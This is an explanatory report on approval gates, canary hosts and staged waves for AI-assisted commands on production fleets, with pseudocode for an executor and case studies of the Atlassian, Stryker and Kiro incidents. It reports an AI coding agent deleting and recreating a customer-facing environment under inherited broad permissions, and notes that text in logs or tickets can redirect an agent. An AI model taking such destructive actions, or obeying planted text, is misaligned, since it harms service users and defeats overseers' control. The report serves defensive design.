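# Human approval for each operation, canary hosts and bounded waves in AI-assisted actions on production machines

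## What a remote action is and why it can fail on every machine at once

Organisations with more than a handful of computers usually manage them from a central console, through a small program that administrators install on every laptop, phone, server and virtual machine. Each managed machine is called an endpoint, or host, and all the hosts an organisation manages through the same tools make up its fleet. A remote action is a command, script, configuration change or wipe that someone sends to hosts through a management tool.

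AI systems now write scripts for this work, pick out the hosts that need attention and, in some products, send the command themselves. A common way to control these actions is to have a person approve each one separately, record the decision, try the action on a few hosts, extend it in groups of limited size and keep a tested way to stop it. These precautions are older than the AI systems, and much of the evidence about them comes from operations that did not involve AI.

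### What the tools can do

Endpoint management tools manage the laptops and phones of an organisation's staff. With Microsoft Intune, for example, an administrator uploads a script and assigns it to a group of devices. According to Microsoft's *Use PowerShell Scripts on Windows Devices in Intune*, the script can run without anyone signed in, and the administrator can run it with the rights of the operating system itself. If the script fails on a device, the device runs it again at each of the next three check-ins. Microsoft also lists ready-made actions in Intune, including wiping, locking or restarting a device, resetting its passcode and replacing the recovery key of its encrypted disk.

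Security staff use remote response tools when they suspect a break-in. Microsoft Defender's "live response" function gives an analyst a remote shell, which is a command line on the distant machine. Microsoft says analysts ordinarily use it to collect files, run scripts and remove suspicious items. CrowdStrike, a rival security company, sells a similar tool that works on thousands of endpoints at a time. In *Automate Response*, CrowdStrike argues that speed matters because criminal intruders need less than 30 minutes on average to move beyond the first machine they enter.

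Configuration systems such as Puppet and Chef mostly manage servers. The operator edits a description of how a host should look, and the system changes every host to match. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers a simpler tool called Run Command. According to AWS's *Run commands at scale*, the operator specifies a label, and the tool runs the command on every server with that label, even if there are hundreds or thousands of them.

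All these tools need high privileges because administrators most want them to do jobs that an ordinary user account cannot, such as installing software for everyone, changing security settings or deleting another user's files. The AWS management program therefore runs as root on Linux and as SYSTEM on Windows, the accounts with the most extensive rights on each. According to AWS's *Restricting access to root-level commands through SSM Agent*, anyone with permission to send commands to the program has root or SYSTEM rights too. AWS recommends limiting that permission by label, so that junior engineers can reach only the test servers and a smaller group of lead engineers can reach production. Such a rule reduces the number of hosts a person can reach but does not limit what a command can do on each one.

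### One mistake on many machines

Administrators deliberately make their hosts alike so that a command that works on one will work on the rest. For the same reason, a wrong command goes wrong on every host in the same way. In a chapter on the history of its automation, Google calls automation a "force multiplier" and adds that multiplying a force does not improve the accuracy of where it is applied. People who do a task by hand hundreds of times also make mistakes, probably more of them, but their mistakes differ from machine to machine, and someone usually notices before the job is done.

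Suppose a script runs on 2,000 hosts, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking. On average two hosts break, and the chance that more than ten do is below 1 in 100,000. Now suppose instead that the script has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error that breaks every host it runs on. The average is still two, but either no hosts break or all 2,000 fail together, as millions of Windows machines did after a faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024. Spare servers can take over from a few broken hosts, but they don't help against a shared error if they have run the same script.

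The blast radius of a shared error is the number of hosts or users it can harm before someone stops it. If a tool reaches *r* hosts a minute and someone stops it after *t* minutes, the blast radius is roughly *r* × *t*, up to the whole list. Tools differ greatly in speed. AWS's Run Command starts with one host, sends to two more once the first has acknowledged the command, and keeps growing exponentially up to a default limit of 50 simultaneous hosts. With a script that takes ten seconds, it gets through 2,000 hosts in about seven minutes. According to Microsoft's *Run live response commands on a device*, a program that sends commands through Defender's live response can make ten calls a minute, each for one device, so the same list takes at least 200 minutes. If someone notices the fault after 15 minutes, Run Command has reached all 2,000 hosts and the Defender interface about 150. Microsoft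 presumably chose the limit to protect its own service, but it also slows the spread of a fault. Speed also helps attackers who gain access to the console, such as those who wiped almost 80,000 devices of the medical-technology company Stryker within hours in March 2026, according to an unnamed source in TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*.

The software company Atlassian (2022) describes a failure of this type that involved customer sites instead of hosts and no AI. Its engineers wanted to delete an outdated add-on from the sites that still had it. The team that requested the deletion supplied the identifiers of entire sites instead of those of the add-on, and the deletion interface accepted both without warning. Colleagues who reviewed the script checked which interface it called and how, but not the identifiers. Testing could not reveal the mistake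 because the identifiers did not exist in the test environment. A first production run on 30 sites went well because its list predated the mix-up. The next run deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes.

That is about 38 sites a minute. The first customer complained eight minutes after the start. If the script deleted sites at an even pace, about 300 were gone by then. Atlassian's own monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard workflow, and staff didn't trace the complaint to the script until 52 minutes after the script had finished. The company knew how to restore a single site but had never built a way to restore hundreds at once, and some customers waited up to 14 days.

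Atlassian's script passed a review, a test and a small first run, but the fatal error was in the list. It therefore helps to define an "operation" strictly as one remote action, in one fixed version, on one fixed list of hosts, for one stated reason. By that definition, the runs on 30 and 883 sites were separate operations, and the success of the smaller one was weak evidence that the larger one would succeed.

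### Three degrees of AI assistance

In an "AI-assisted" action, a model may draft a script that a person then reads and runs on hosts they choose. The model may instead submit a whole operation, with script, host list and reason, to a gate, a checkpoint that lets nothing through without approval. Or it may hold the credentials and act on its own.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on such systems in network and IT operations and makes a similar distinction. It describes each level of autonomy by the tools the system may use to read data, the tools it may use to make changes, and the gates it cannot bypass, and it separates the right to propose a change from the right to execute it. The survey's search, which ran to August 2026, found 13 systems that researchers had evaluated on operational work. Eight only read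 data and gave advice. The other five proposed changes or executed them within narrow limits, mostly in test settings, and no study followed a system through the full chain of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. Companies surely run systems that nobody has written up, as the survey acknowledges, but there is little published evidence on the riskier systems that propose or execute changes.

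When a model only drafts scripts, the main change is that there are more of them and they look tidy. A person who used to need an hour to write a script now gets one in a minute, and has thought about it for only that minute. The script will run without errors on the machine where the user tries it, but it can still be wrong. For example, a clean-up script may use a setting on the host to build the path of the folder it empties. If that setting is missing, the path may point to the top-level folder of the disk, and the script then deletes everything in it. People have made this mistake for decades, but a model can make it in more scripts per day, for users who could not have written the script themselves and are less likely to spot it.

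A model that proposes whole operations also supplies the host list, which adds a second source of error. The list depends on inventories, tickets, logs and runbooks (written instructions for routine tasks), which go out of date. Bilal and colleagues note that runbooks lag behind the systems they describe, that stored configurations drift from the live state, and that outsiders can influence some of the text in logs. Their rule is that a system may use untrusted material to form a hypothesis but must not change anything based on it without an independent check.

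Automation can draw a wrong conclusion from accurate data. Google describes a large storage cluster in which engineers left the first of each machine's twelve disks unused for speed. A year later, an automated process took an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no data, and wiped the whole cluster. Copies elsewhere saved the data. The process used no language model, but it relied on an inference that had held until then. A model that assembles a host list from indirect signs makes the same sort of inference all the time, and a person reviewing the action may not see the resulting list. The machine-retirement script in Google's *Postmortem Culture*, which erases disks beyond recovery, picks its targets with a filter. Someone who reads those few lines of code can learn how the script chooses machines, but not which ones it will choose.

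Proposals also arrive faster, while the number of people who can judge them stays the same. This is likely to cause approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to requests because they have to approve so many.

Once the model holds credentials, any of these errors can reach the hosts without a person checking it first, and only the limits that the tools enforce can stop it. Sending commands through an AI assistant is already an ordinary product feature for single hosts. CrowdStrike promotes a connection that lets an analyst isolate a machine from the network without leaving the assistant. The analyst still gives the instruction, but the assistant sends the command.

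### One operation from start to finish

The controls on such systems borrow from three older practices. Two-person rules, used for bank vaults and nuclear weapons, require a second person to agree before anyone can take a dangerous step. Change management, a routine in IT departments, requires staff to describe, assess and approve a change to a live system before they make it. Staged software release gives a new version to a small share of users first, and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong.

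In the hypothetical case that serves as this report's standard example, the disks of 2,000 servers are filling up, and an AI system drafts a script that deletes old temporary files.

The proposal consists of the exact script, the list of 2,000 hosts and the reason for running the script. The list has to name each host. If it gave a label such as "production" instead, Run Command would look up the matching servers when it sent the script, and these might not be the ones the approver had in mind.

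A person other than the requester then reads the proposal and accepts or refuses it, which makes this a two-person approval. The approver grants a per-operation authorization, which covers only this operation and ends with it. The usual alternative is a standing permission, a right to act that lasts until someone removes it, like the lead engineers' access at AWS. Just-in-time access is between the two. It gives a person or system a right to act, on request, for a limited period. An authorization record stores the approver's name, the host list, the script version, the rationale, the time and, later, the outcome.

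A program called the executor, not the AI system, sends actions to the machines. It holds the credentials and runs only what someone has approved. Google built a forerunner because it was concerned about the many engineers who had root access to many machines. It replaced their direct logins with a small service on each host that made changes for them, within each person's permissions, and logged each request, who made it and the result.

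The executor first runs the script on 20 canary hosts, so that faults show before the script touches the rest. People or monitoring programs then watch the results during a wait called the bake time. If the canaries stay healthy, the executor moves on to the first of four waves, which are groups of limited size whose machines receive the operation together. It waits again before starting each later wave.

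| Stage | Hosts in this stage | Hosts reached so far | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary hosts | 20 | 20 | 1% |
| Wave 1 | 80 | 100 | 5% |
| Wave 2 | 300 | 400 | 20% |
| Wave 3 | 800 | 1,200 | 60% |
| Wave 4 | 800 | 2,000 | 100% |

The third column gives the blast radius if the fault is discovered during the wait after that stage. An error that immediately breaks each host it reaches should affect 20 machines. One that takes longer than the bake time to show can affect 100 or 400 before anyone sees it.

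A failure threshold stops an operation automatically when a set number or share of hosts has failed, so the person watching doesn't have to decide when to halt it. For example, if Run Command targets 50 hosts with a limit of 10%, AWS stops sending the command at the sixth error, though hosts that have already started are left to finish and may also fail. This kind of threshold counts only errors the tool reports, so it would not have stopped Atlassian's 883 deletions, all of which did what the command asked.

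If the operation crosses the threshold or someone calls a halt, the abort path is the prepared way to stop it and return the affected hosts to a safe state. The abort path has to reach the hosts themselves. Microsoft warns that cancelling a command in Defender's live response cancels it only in the web portal, so the change may continue on the host. For the clean-up script, returning to a safe state may also mean restoring deleted files from a backup, host by host.

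If all five stages succeed, the executor records the outcome and the authorization expires. When the disks fill up again next month, running the same script requires a new proposal with a new list.

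## Standing permissions, temporary access and approval for each operation

In the disk clean-up example, the script needs a new approval every month because nobody has a lasting right to run it. Many organisations instead give an administrator a role, and the administrator keeps the role's rights until someone removes them. An AI agent that works through the administrator's account has the same rights.

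### Four ways to grant authority

A standing permission covers a type of action on a set of hosts, such as "run commands on production servers". The person granting it decides once, often when an employee joins or a program goes into service, and can't know which commands will follow. Suppose the organisation in the example has 10,000 production servers, and the disks of 2,000 of them are filling up. An agent with a standing permission for production can run its clean-up script on all 10,000 servers at any hour, and so can anyone who steals its credentials.

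Just-in-time access gives the same rights for a limited time. The administrator's account has no special rights by default. To do a piece of work, the administrator activates a role, sometimes with a colleague's approval, and the role expires after a period the organisation sets, such as an hour. According to American Banker's *Iran-linked cyberattack prompts Microsoft Intune warnings*, Unit 42, the threat research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recommends this over standing permissions. Microsoft (2026) gives the same advice to organisations that use Intune.

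When one person approves each operation, the grant is much smaller. It covers one version of the script on the 2,000 named hosts and ends when the operation does. The approver may be the engineer who asked the agent for the script. That engineer has a chance to catch the agent's mistake before it reaches a host. But an attacker who takes over the engineer's account can both submit and approve a request.

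Two-person approval covers the same single operation but bars the requester from approving it, so a thief with one account can only submit requests. This protection fails if an engineer tells an AI agent to clean up the disks, the agent submits the proposal under its own name, and the engineer approves it. The system records two names, but only one person took part, and a thief with the engineer's account could have done the same. To prevent this, the system has to treat the engineer as a requester too.

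| Model | What it grants | For how long | On which hosts | What a mistaken agent can do | What a thief with one account can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing permission | Any command the role allows | Until someone removes it | All hosts in the role's scope | Run a wrong command on all of them at any time | Run any command the role allows, at any time |
| Just-in-time access | Any command the role allows | A set period, such as an hour | All hosts in the role's scope | Run a wrong command on all of them while access lasts | The same while access lasts, and again later if the thief can activate the role |
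| Approval by one person | One script in one version | Until the operation ends | The hosts on the list | Propose a wrong operation, which runs if the approver misses the fault | Propose and approve any operation, if the account belongs to an approver |
| Two-person approval | One script in one version | Until the operation ends | The hosts on the list | Propose a wrong operation, which runs if the approver misses the fault | Propose any operation, but not approve it |

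A second person therefore adds only one more check against an agent's mistakes, but helps more against stolen accounts and malicious employees.

### What remains possible within the hour

Just-in-time access reduces the time during which a stolen account is dangerous. An administrator who activates a role for one hour on each of five days has it for 5 of the week's 168 hours. A thief who gets into the account at a random moment that week, and can't activate the role, has about a 3% chance of finding it active.

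A thief who has stolen an administrator's password can stay in the account and wait for the next time the role is activated, or activate it themselves if that takes only the password. Microsoft therefore advises organisations to make administrators sign in again, using a method that resists phishing, when they activate a role.

The 3% does not help against an agent's mistakes, because the agent makes them while it is working, when the role is active.

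An hour of access is also long enough for a mistake to reach every production server. At its default settings, AWS's Run Command can run a ten-second script on all 10,000 in about 34 minutes. An engineer who activates a production role to clean the disks on 2,000 servers can accidentally run the script on the other 8,000 before the role expires. The role isn't limited to cleaning disks, so the engineer or the agent can also restart the servers, change their security settings or erase them.

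Some organisations require a colleague to approve the activation of temporary access. This check is limited because the colleague sees only a role, a duration and perhaps a line of explanation, such as "production administrator, one hour, disk clean-up". The colleague can judge whether the engineer should be working on production today, but can't check commands that may not exist yet, such as a script with a wrong path that an agent writes 20 minutes later.

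An organisation can limit what a role permits as well as how long access lasts. Microsoft recommends both, with roles that cover only certain actions on certain devices, such as those in one region or business unit. An organisation that narrows a role to one fixed script on one fixed list of hosts is using per-operation authorization.

### The Stryker attack

The attack on the medical-technology company Stryker on 11 March 2026 involved no AI. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, reported the same day that the attackers appeared to have used Intune to send every connected device a remote wipe, a command companies normally use on lost or retired laptops. A later BleepingComputer report, as summarised by TechRadar, said the attackers took over an Intune administrator's account, used it to create a Global Administrator account with even wider rights, and sent the wipe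 from the new account. Each report relied on an unnamed source.

The number of devices is uncertain. Stryker's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors dated 23 March, does not give one. BleepingComputer's source put it at almost 80,000, while the attackers, a group called Handala with links to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed more than 200,000. Stryker has about 56,000 employees, so these figures amount to about 1.4 and 3.6 devices per employee. The higher figure is possible, since Handala counted servers too, but the group had good reason to exaggerate. Investigators found no evidence for its claim that it had also copied 50 terabytes of data.

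In *Customer Updates* (2026), Stryker reported that the attack had also disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and that some surgeries with personalised implants had to be rescheduled because of late deliveries. On 10 April, a month after the attack, Whooley (2026) reported in *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* that the company had said in a regulatory filing that its operations were fully restored. Stryker later told investors that the attack had a material effect on its first-quarter earnings, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

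On 18 March CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to adopt the advice that Microsoft had published four days earlier. They should give each administrator only the rights the job requires, protect sign-ins against phishing, and require approval from "a second administrative account" for wipes, scripts and other high-impact actions. American Banker points out that the joint council of US bank regulators already expects more than one privileged user to approve certain administrative changes.

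That rule could plausibly have stopped the wipe. ProCircular, a security consultancy, argues that the attackers would have needed a second privileged account to approve it. Even a tired approver would probably have questioned a request to wipe tens of thousands of devices at once.

The argument depends on Stryker having had no rule in force that required a second approval. Neither the company's filing nor CISA's alert establishes whether it did. If it did, the attackers got around the rule, and the case would be evidence against it.

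ProCircular also has to assume that the attackers could not produce the second approval themselves. If BleepingComputer's source is right, they could create administrators, so they could probably have created a second one to approve the wipe. Changing the list of approvers must therefore be at least as hard as getting a wipe approved. Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* argues more broadly that Intune now helps determine who can do what in a company, and that organisations should guard it as closely as the system that holds their user accounts. On this view, CISA's measures are necessary, but they mostly harden individual administrators' accounts.

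Some of the damage may not have come through Intune, and a rule inside Intune governs only actions taken through it. Stryker first told customers that it had found no malware, but corrected this in its 23 March filing, reporting that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity. An attached letter from Unit 42 lists effects on Stryker's identity system, servers and workstations. The law firm Alston & Bird is more careful than ProCircular here and writes only that a second approval addresses "some of the activity" in the attack.

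A second approval would probably have prevented the mass wipe through Intune, provided the attackers could not also get into the approver's account. Just-in-time access alone looks like much weaker protection. If the attackers wiped 80,000 devices in three hours, a single one-hour activation would have been long enough to wipe about 27,000.

### Why the second account has to be independent

CISA wrote of a second "account" and not a second person, which is accurate, because software can check only accounts. For an attacker, the chance of holding both is

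P(both accounts) = P(first account) × P(second account, given the first).

Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over any given administrator's account in a year. If the approver's account is fully independent, the chance of getting both is 1 in 10,000. But suppose that in half of cases the first account gives the attacker a way into the second, perhaps because the first administrator can reset the second one's password. The chance of getting both is then 1 in 200, so requiring the second administrator's approval halves the risk instead of cutting it by a factor of 100.

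Organisations list many approvers so that someone is always available, but a long list also weakens the rule. If any one of ten colleagues can approve an operation, and an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of controlling each colleague's account, the attacker has an almost 10% chance of controlling at least one.

An independent approver should therefore have a different device and sign-in key from the requester, not just a different name. Neither of them should be able to reset the other's account, appoint new approvers or switch off the approval rule. Even with separate accounts, their judgements may not be independent, because both may rely on the same summary of the operation, written by the agent that proposed it.

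The executor, the program that runs approved operations, must hold standing permissions on all the hosts it serves, and its account needs nobody's approval. An attacker with its credentials could send commands to the hosts directly, and no approver would see a request. Programs in Microsoft's cloud often sign in with their own accounts, called service principals, and attackers look for these. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes attacks driven by AI agents in which the intruders used compromised service principals to explore systems, delete resources and gain access to further credentials. Approval for each operation thus takes standing permissions away from people and agents but leaves them with the executor, which the organisation has to guard especially well.

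### The Kiro outage at AWS

A 13-hour outage at AWS in December 2025 involved an AI agent, though it affected a single cloud service and not a fleet of hosts. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set of resources the service ran on.

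The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who used them and gave them that engineer's permissions. A change like this normally needed a second person's approval, but here the engineer could go ahead alone. A senior AWS employee described at least two such outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". The other involved Q Developer, a different Amazon tool.

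Amazon rejected this account in a public statement. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". It described the interruption as brief but did not give a duration. In other replies quoted by The Decoder, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts.

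The two sides disagree more about what to call the incident than about what happened. Both describe an engineer who had more permissions than intended, and Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. It is harder to tell whether a person would have done so, and one incident is little evidence of whether agents make more mistakes than people. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that they do.

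Even on Amazon's own account, this looks like a failure of a standing permission. A role was broader than intended, and apparently nobody noticed until the agent used it. Amazon gave a similar explanation for an incident on its retail site in March 2026, acknowledging that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. Overly broad roles matter more once agents inherit them. Amazon has set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro among its staff, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, so any excess rights engineers have accumulated are increasingly available to an agent too.

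Approval for each operation would not necessarily have prevented the outage. If Kiro asks for authorization by default, a form of one-person approval was already available, and either the engineer had told Kiro not to ask, or Kiro asked and the engineer agreed. It is unclear from the published accounts which happened. In the first case, the control failed because the engineer it was meant to slow down could switch it off, and in the second, it was working but the engineer made the wrong decision.

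A second approver would have had a better chance of stopping the deletion, but only if they saw that specific operation before it ran. Approving "let Kiro fix this fault" at the outset would not have helped if the agent decided on the deletion later. The approver would also have needed to know that customers were using the environment and that rebuilding it would take many hours. Engineers often delete and recreate cloud environments, and the same plan would have been unremarkable on a test system. Finally, the agent would have needed credentials that did not let it proceed without approval, so the engineer could not have lent it their own account.

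Amazon's remedy was "mandatory peer review for production access". This could mean that a colleague reviews each change, or only that a colleague reviews the engineer's access to the production system. In the second case, the remedy is close to just-in-time access with an approval step, and an agent could still delete the environment once its engineer had access.

### The case for standing permissions

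Neither case shows that organisations should abolish standing permissions. The most obvious reason to keep some is speed. According to CrowdStrike, defenders have less than half an hour on average before an intruder spreads. Suppose a monitoring program finds signs of a break-in on a laptop at three in the morning. If the approver on call takes 20 minutes to wake up, sign in and read the request, most of that time is gone. A program with a standing permission to cut the laptop off from the network can do it in seconds. If the alarm was false, one employee has no connection until someone restores it.

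An organisation that requires approvals also has to make sure somebody is available to give them. Microsoft tells Intune customers to decide who can approve, how quickly they must respond and what happens during an incident, and to prepare an emergency way to bypass the rule. This takes staff, and the software that collects approvals can fail, possibly in the same outage that someone is trying to repair. A standing permission depends on fewer people and systems. A small company with only one administrator may not be able to use two-person approval.

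Standing permissions can also lead to better decisions, which I find the most persuasive argument for them when the action is routine. Three experienced engineers can spend an afternoon deciding exactly what an agent may do, test the permission and revise it a month later. A person who has to approve the same harmless action 200 times a week won't give any single request that much thought.

A standing permission works best when it is narrow and the action it allows does little harm. Reading how full the disks are on 2,000 servers changes nothing on them, so the worst result of a mistaken reading is a bad proposal, which an approver can still refuse. Isolating a laptop does change its state, but it is easy to reverse.

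The number of hosts matters as much as the type of action, because isolating one laptop by mistake is a nuisance, while isolating every laptop in the company is an outage. A sensible permission would therefore include a rate limit, such as five laptops an hour. A faulty program, or a thief with its credentials, could then isolate at most 40 laptops in an eight-hour night, as long as neither can raise the limit.

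Someone also has to review narrow permissions from time to time, because roles tend to grow. People add rights to solve immediate problems, and removing them later may break something. Microsoft's first recommendation to Intune customers is to list who holds broad roles and remove any that don't match a defined job. In the disk example, the agent could reasonably have standing permission to measure free space and draft the clean-up script. Standing permission to delete files on 2,000 servers would be much riskier, because a wrong path in the script could destroy data on all of them.

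## What the approval record contains and how it is enforced

The disk clean-up therefore needs a person's approval before it starts. If a colleague gives that approval by typing "fine, go ahead" into a chat, nobody can establish afterwards whether it covered the script that ran or the hosts it ran on. An authorization record settles both points, and the executor can check it before sending anything. A completed record for the 2,000 servers might look like this:

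| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operation | 1147 |
| Requesters | Disk maintenance agent, on instructions from R. Osei |
| Approver | M. Lindqvist, at 10:05 |
| Script | clean-temp, version 7 |
| Parameters | Folder /srv/app/tmp, files older than 14 days |
| Hash of script and parameters | 9f2c…e41b |
| Host list | 2,000 host identifiers, in order of stage |
| Hash of host list | 51d0…7ac3 |
| Rationale | At 09:40 every listed disk was at least 85% full, and old temporary files took up at least 20 GB of each |
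| Wave plan | 20, 80, 300, 800 and 800 hosts, at least one hour apart |
| Stop conditions | Any failed canary host, or failures on more than 1% of a later wave |
| Expiry | 18:00 the same day |
| Outcome | Finished at 14:40; 1,991 hosts cleaned, 9 offline, none failed |

### What each field is for

The record names the approver so that the executor can check that the approver isn't also a requester, and so that investigators know later whom to ask. The name has to belong to one person. If ten engineers share an account called "ops-admin", the record can't show which of them approved the clean-up, or whether the approver also requested it. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, tells organisations to consider the lack of accountability before they allow shared accounts.

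The example lists Osei as a requester alongside the agent so that Osei can't approve the operation alone. NIST's control on dual authorization, another term for two-person approval, requires "the approval of two authorized individuals". An AI agent is presumably not an authorized individual, so its proposal plus one engineer's approval would not meet this requirement. Osei and Lindqvist together would meet it if Osei has read the proposal and endorses it.

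The host list prevents an operation from spreading to more hosts after someone has approved it. The owner of a broken server will first ask whether the clean-up was supposed to touch that server, and the list contains the answer.

A script's name doesn't identify it well enough, because someone can edit the script between the review and the run. In the tool described by the software manual *Edit a Script*, saving a new version applies it to all existing occurrences of the script on servers and workstations. According to *Clone Scripts*, from the security company Qualys, users who want to edit a script that has already run must instead edit a copy, and the copy needs its own review and approval even if the original was approved.

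Parameters are the values a script receives when it starts. Version 7 of the clean-up script deletes old temporary files when given the folder and age in the table. Given the top-level folder and an age of zero days, the same version tries to delete everything on the disk. Microsoft's *Learn more about PowerShell script security* describes parameters as a way to defer decisions until run time, and advises administrators to permit only predefined parameters and check their values against a pattern. A record for one operation can be stricter and fix the exact values.

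The rationale should contain a claim that someone can check. "Disk maintenance" is useless as a reason because it can't be wrong. Anyone with access to the monitoring data could check the entry in the table, which would be wrong if 300 of the disks were half empty. Atlassian's reviewers might have prevented the deletion of 883 customer sites if the request had included the claim that every identifier on the list belonged to the outdated add-on, since looking up a single identifier would have disproved it.

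The approval also has an expiry time, which limits how much the servers can change after the approver has assessed them. Lindqvist judged the servers as they were that morning, and by next week a developer may have started to keep something valuable in the temporary folder. The expiry time has to allow for all five stages, which in this case take between four and five hours.

If the record left out the wave plan, whoever ran the operation could send the script to all 2,000 hosts at once and still be within the approval. The record also needs to include the stop conditions, because someone who has to set them in the middle of an operation, with 12 hosts already down and most of the work done, will be tempted to make them lenient. The stop conditions must define failure, which for the clean-up could be an error from the script, a server that no longer passes its health check, or more than 50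 GB deleted on one host. The deletion limit is meant to catch a script that does the wrong thing without reporting an error.

The executor fills in the outcome for each host as its result arrives. Atlassian's staff could probably have connected the first complaint with the script in a minute or two if they'd had a list of outcomes searchable by site. In the clean-up example, the outcome also identifies the nine servers whose disks are still full.

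### How the executor enforces the record

The approval record prevents nothing unless the executor compares it with what it is about to send. The executor can do this with hashes. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a 64-character code. The same file always produces the same code, changing even one character changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same code. NIST suggests using hash functions, checksums or digital signatures to check authorized programs before they run.

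When the agent submits its proposal, the gate looks up which hosts match the query, stores them as a fixed list and hashes the list. It also hashes the script together with its parameters. The approver then signs the record with a private key that nobody else holds. The signature covers every field except the outcome, so the executor can use the matching public key to detect any later change to those fields.

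```
prepare(script, parameters, query):
    hosts = look_up(query)                  # once, then keep this list
    record.action_hash = hash(script, parameters)
    record.hosts_hash  = hash(hosts)
    add id, requesters, rationale, wave plan, stop conditions, expiry
    signature = approver_signs(record)

run_stage(n, record, signature, script, parameters, hosts):
    refuse if signature does not match record
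    refuse if signer is a requester, or is not on the approver list
    refuse if now > record.expiry
    refuse if hash(script, parameters) != record.action_hash
    refuse if hash(hosts) != record.hosts_hash
    refuse if operation has stopped, or n != next_stage[record.id]
    next_stage[record.id] = n + 1           # save this before sending
    send script and parameters to the hosts of stage n
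    write each host's result to the log
```

The executor repeats all the checks before each stage, because someone could replace the script or extend the list during the hour between two waves. In this version, one approval covers all five stages, though an organisation could ask for a new approval before the larger waves.

The counter `next_stage` makes the approval single-use. Without it, someone could resubmit the same valid record at 17:00, and the executor would run the clean-up again, deleting files that have become old enough since the first run. The executor saves the new value before it sends anything, so if it crashes halfway through wave 3, it won't restart that wave by itself. An engineer has to find out which of the 800 hosts have run the script and propose a new operation for the rest. This is tedious, but an executor that restarted the wave automatically might run a script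 twice on the same host, which is harmless for some scripts and destructive for others.

If the executor hashes the script file and then reads it from disk again to send it, an attacker can swap the file between the two steps. The executor should therefore send the same copy it checked. The approval screen should also display the copy that the gate hashed, or the approver may sign a different script from the one they read.

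A matching hash proves only that the script is the one the approver signed. Microsoft warns that authors can disguise what a PowerShell script does, and that an approver may not detect a malicious one by reading it. If Lindqvist signs such a script, the executor will run it on the 2,000 hosts on the list.

### Host lists that change during the operation

People who manage servers usually select them with a query such as "all machines with package X". A query is a good way to draft the list, but an approver who signs the query itself doesn't know which machines the operation will reach, because the matches can change after approval. Suppose the query matches 2,000 web servers at 10:05, and at noon another team installs software that includes package X on 500 database servers. Wave 4 then reaches databases that nobody considered. Anyone who can install the package on a host, or change the host's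 label, can also deliberately add that host to an operation that already has approval.

A fixed list of hosts also prevents the tool from skipping servers when an operation changes the results of its own query. In the clean-up example, the query might be "production servers with disks at least 85% full". Once the script has run on the 20 canary hosts, their disks are less than 85% full, so they drop out of the results and the remaining hosts move up 20 places. If the tool then repeats the query and sends wave 1 to positions 21 to 100, it reaches the hosts originally at 41 to 120 and skips the 20 originally at 21 to 40, without an error message.

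The fleet also changes after approval. If an organisation replaces 2% of its servers each day, about 40 of the 2,000 will be gone a day later, with about 40 new ones in their place. The simplest rule is that the list may shrink but not grow. The executor skips any host that has disappeared and records this in the outcome. New hosts get the change in the next operation, which needs its own approval, or when the organisation builds them. If many hosts join, it is usually better to correct the template they are built from than to run scripts on them afterwards.

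A host that is switched off also needs a rule. Organisations use Microsoft Configuration Manager to manage Windows computers. According to Prajwal Desai's *How to Deploy PowerShell Scripts using SCCM*, a script run from it has one hour to reach a machine, and an administrator has to run it again on any machine that was off during that time. The nine offline servers in the example should go into a new operation for the same reason as the new hosts, since nobody may be watching when the servers come back.

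Listing hosts by fixed names isn't quite enough, because organisations reuse names. If an engineer retires a web server called "app-0412" and gives its name to a database server, the approved list now includes the database server. The record should use identifiers that the inventory never assigns twice. A machine's role can also change while its identifier stays the same, so just before the script runs, the executor can check that the host still has the role and the full disk that justified the operation, and skip the host if not. This check doesn't need another approval because it can only remove hosts.

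### Scripts that fetch code when they run

A script's behavior can change even though its text stays the same. Many installation scripts mainly download a program from a web address and run it. The hash covers the script's text but not the program, which the owner of the address can replace at any time. An instruction to install the "latest" version of a package has the same problem.

This also undermines the canary hosts. If the canaries download the program at 10:10 and the maker releases a new version at 13:00, the 1,600 hosts in waves 3 and 4 run code that no canary has run. An attacker who takes over the download site can wait until the canaries have passed, then replace the program with a malicious one.

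The script should therefore specify the version and hash of every file it downloads, and stop if a file doesn't match. The approver's signature then covers the downloads indirectly, because the hashes are part of the script. The organisation can also copy the files to its own storage in advance and have the executor send them with the script. Neither measure covers what is already on each host, such as its settings and system libraries, so the clean-up script that builds a path from a missing setting would still pass every hash check.

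### Keeping the agent away from the credentials

Instructing a model to ask for permission before it changes anything is worth doing, but it can't replace an approval gate. The model may misjudge which actions count as changes, and text in a log file or ticket that it reads may contradict the instruction. If the agent has the credentials when this happens, it will run the command without approval.

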